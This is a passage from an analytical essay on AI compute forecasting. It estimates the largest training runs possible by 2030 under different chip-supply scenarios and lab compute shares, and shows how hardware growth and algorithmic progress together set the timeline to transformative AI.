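The size of the largest run varies about 7-fold with the scenario and 17-fold with the share. A laboratory's decision about how to use its chips could therefore matter more than the growth of the chip industry. The International AI Safety Report's figure of 10,000 times GPT-4 is possible even in the slow scenario if one laboratory concentrates its compute. The report's figure of 100,000 times requires both heavy concentration and a chip supply well above the middle scenario.

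Neither share is a very good guess. Grok 4 came from a company with much less compute than OpenAI or Google, so larger laboratories could already have trained a bigger model. But a laboratory that put half its chips into one run would have to give up many experiments and paying customers. A 5-gigawatt training system is a useful middle case. With chips from 2029, it would hold about 21 million H100e and could do 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months, about 13,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. So the trend figure of 10,000 times is still achievable by 2030, though a delay of a year or two would not be surprising. A laboratory might also choose a smaller run, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, if it has a better use for its chips.

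### What this means for AI timelines

Cotra's method uses a compute forecast to estimate when developers will reach a required amount. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* works similarly, combining a compute requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Its default settings give a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

The date when AI reaches a given capability depends on algorithmic progress as well as chips. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, and that training compute grows at the same rate as compute sold. The table shows how many years that would take under low, middle and high estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress.

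| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 6.6 years | 5.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 3x | 4.1 years | 3.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 10x | 2.4 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |

At a 3x efficiency gain, the slow and fast scenarios differ by about a year. The top and bottom rows differ by two to four years. Hardware matters more if algorithms improve slowly. It also matters more than the table shows if researchers need chips to find better algorithms.

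The amount of compute required is even less certain. Cotra's biological comparisons differed by many orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether the right figure here is 1,000 or a million. If it is a million, every number in the table doubles. Compute forecasts are therefore much better for estimating how quickly developers can approach a given threshold than for locating it.

If growth in computing power slowed around 2030, the likely arrival dates for transformative AI after that would be more spread out. If compute then grew only 1.6x a year and algorithms still improved 3x, another thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about 4.4 years instead of 3.6. So if today's rapid growth doesn't produce transformative AI by the early 2030s, the chance of it arriving in any given year would probably fall, unless AI had by then become useful enough to speed up research or chipmaking.
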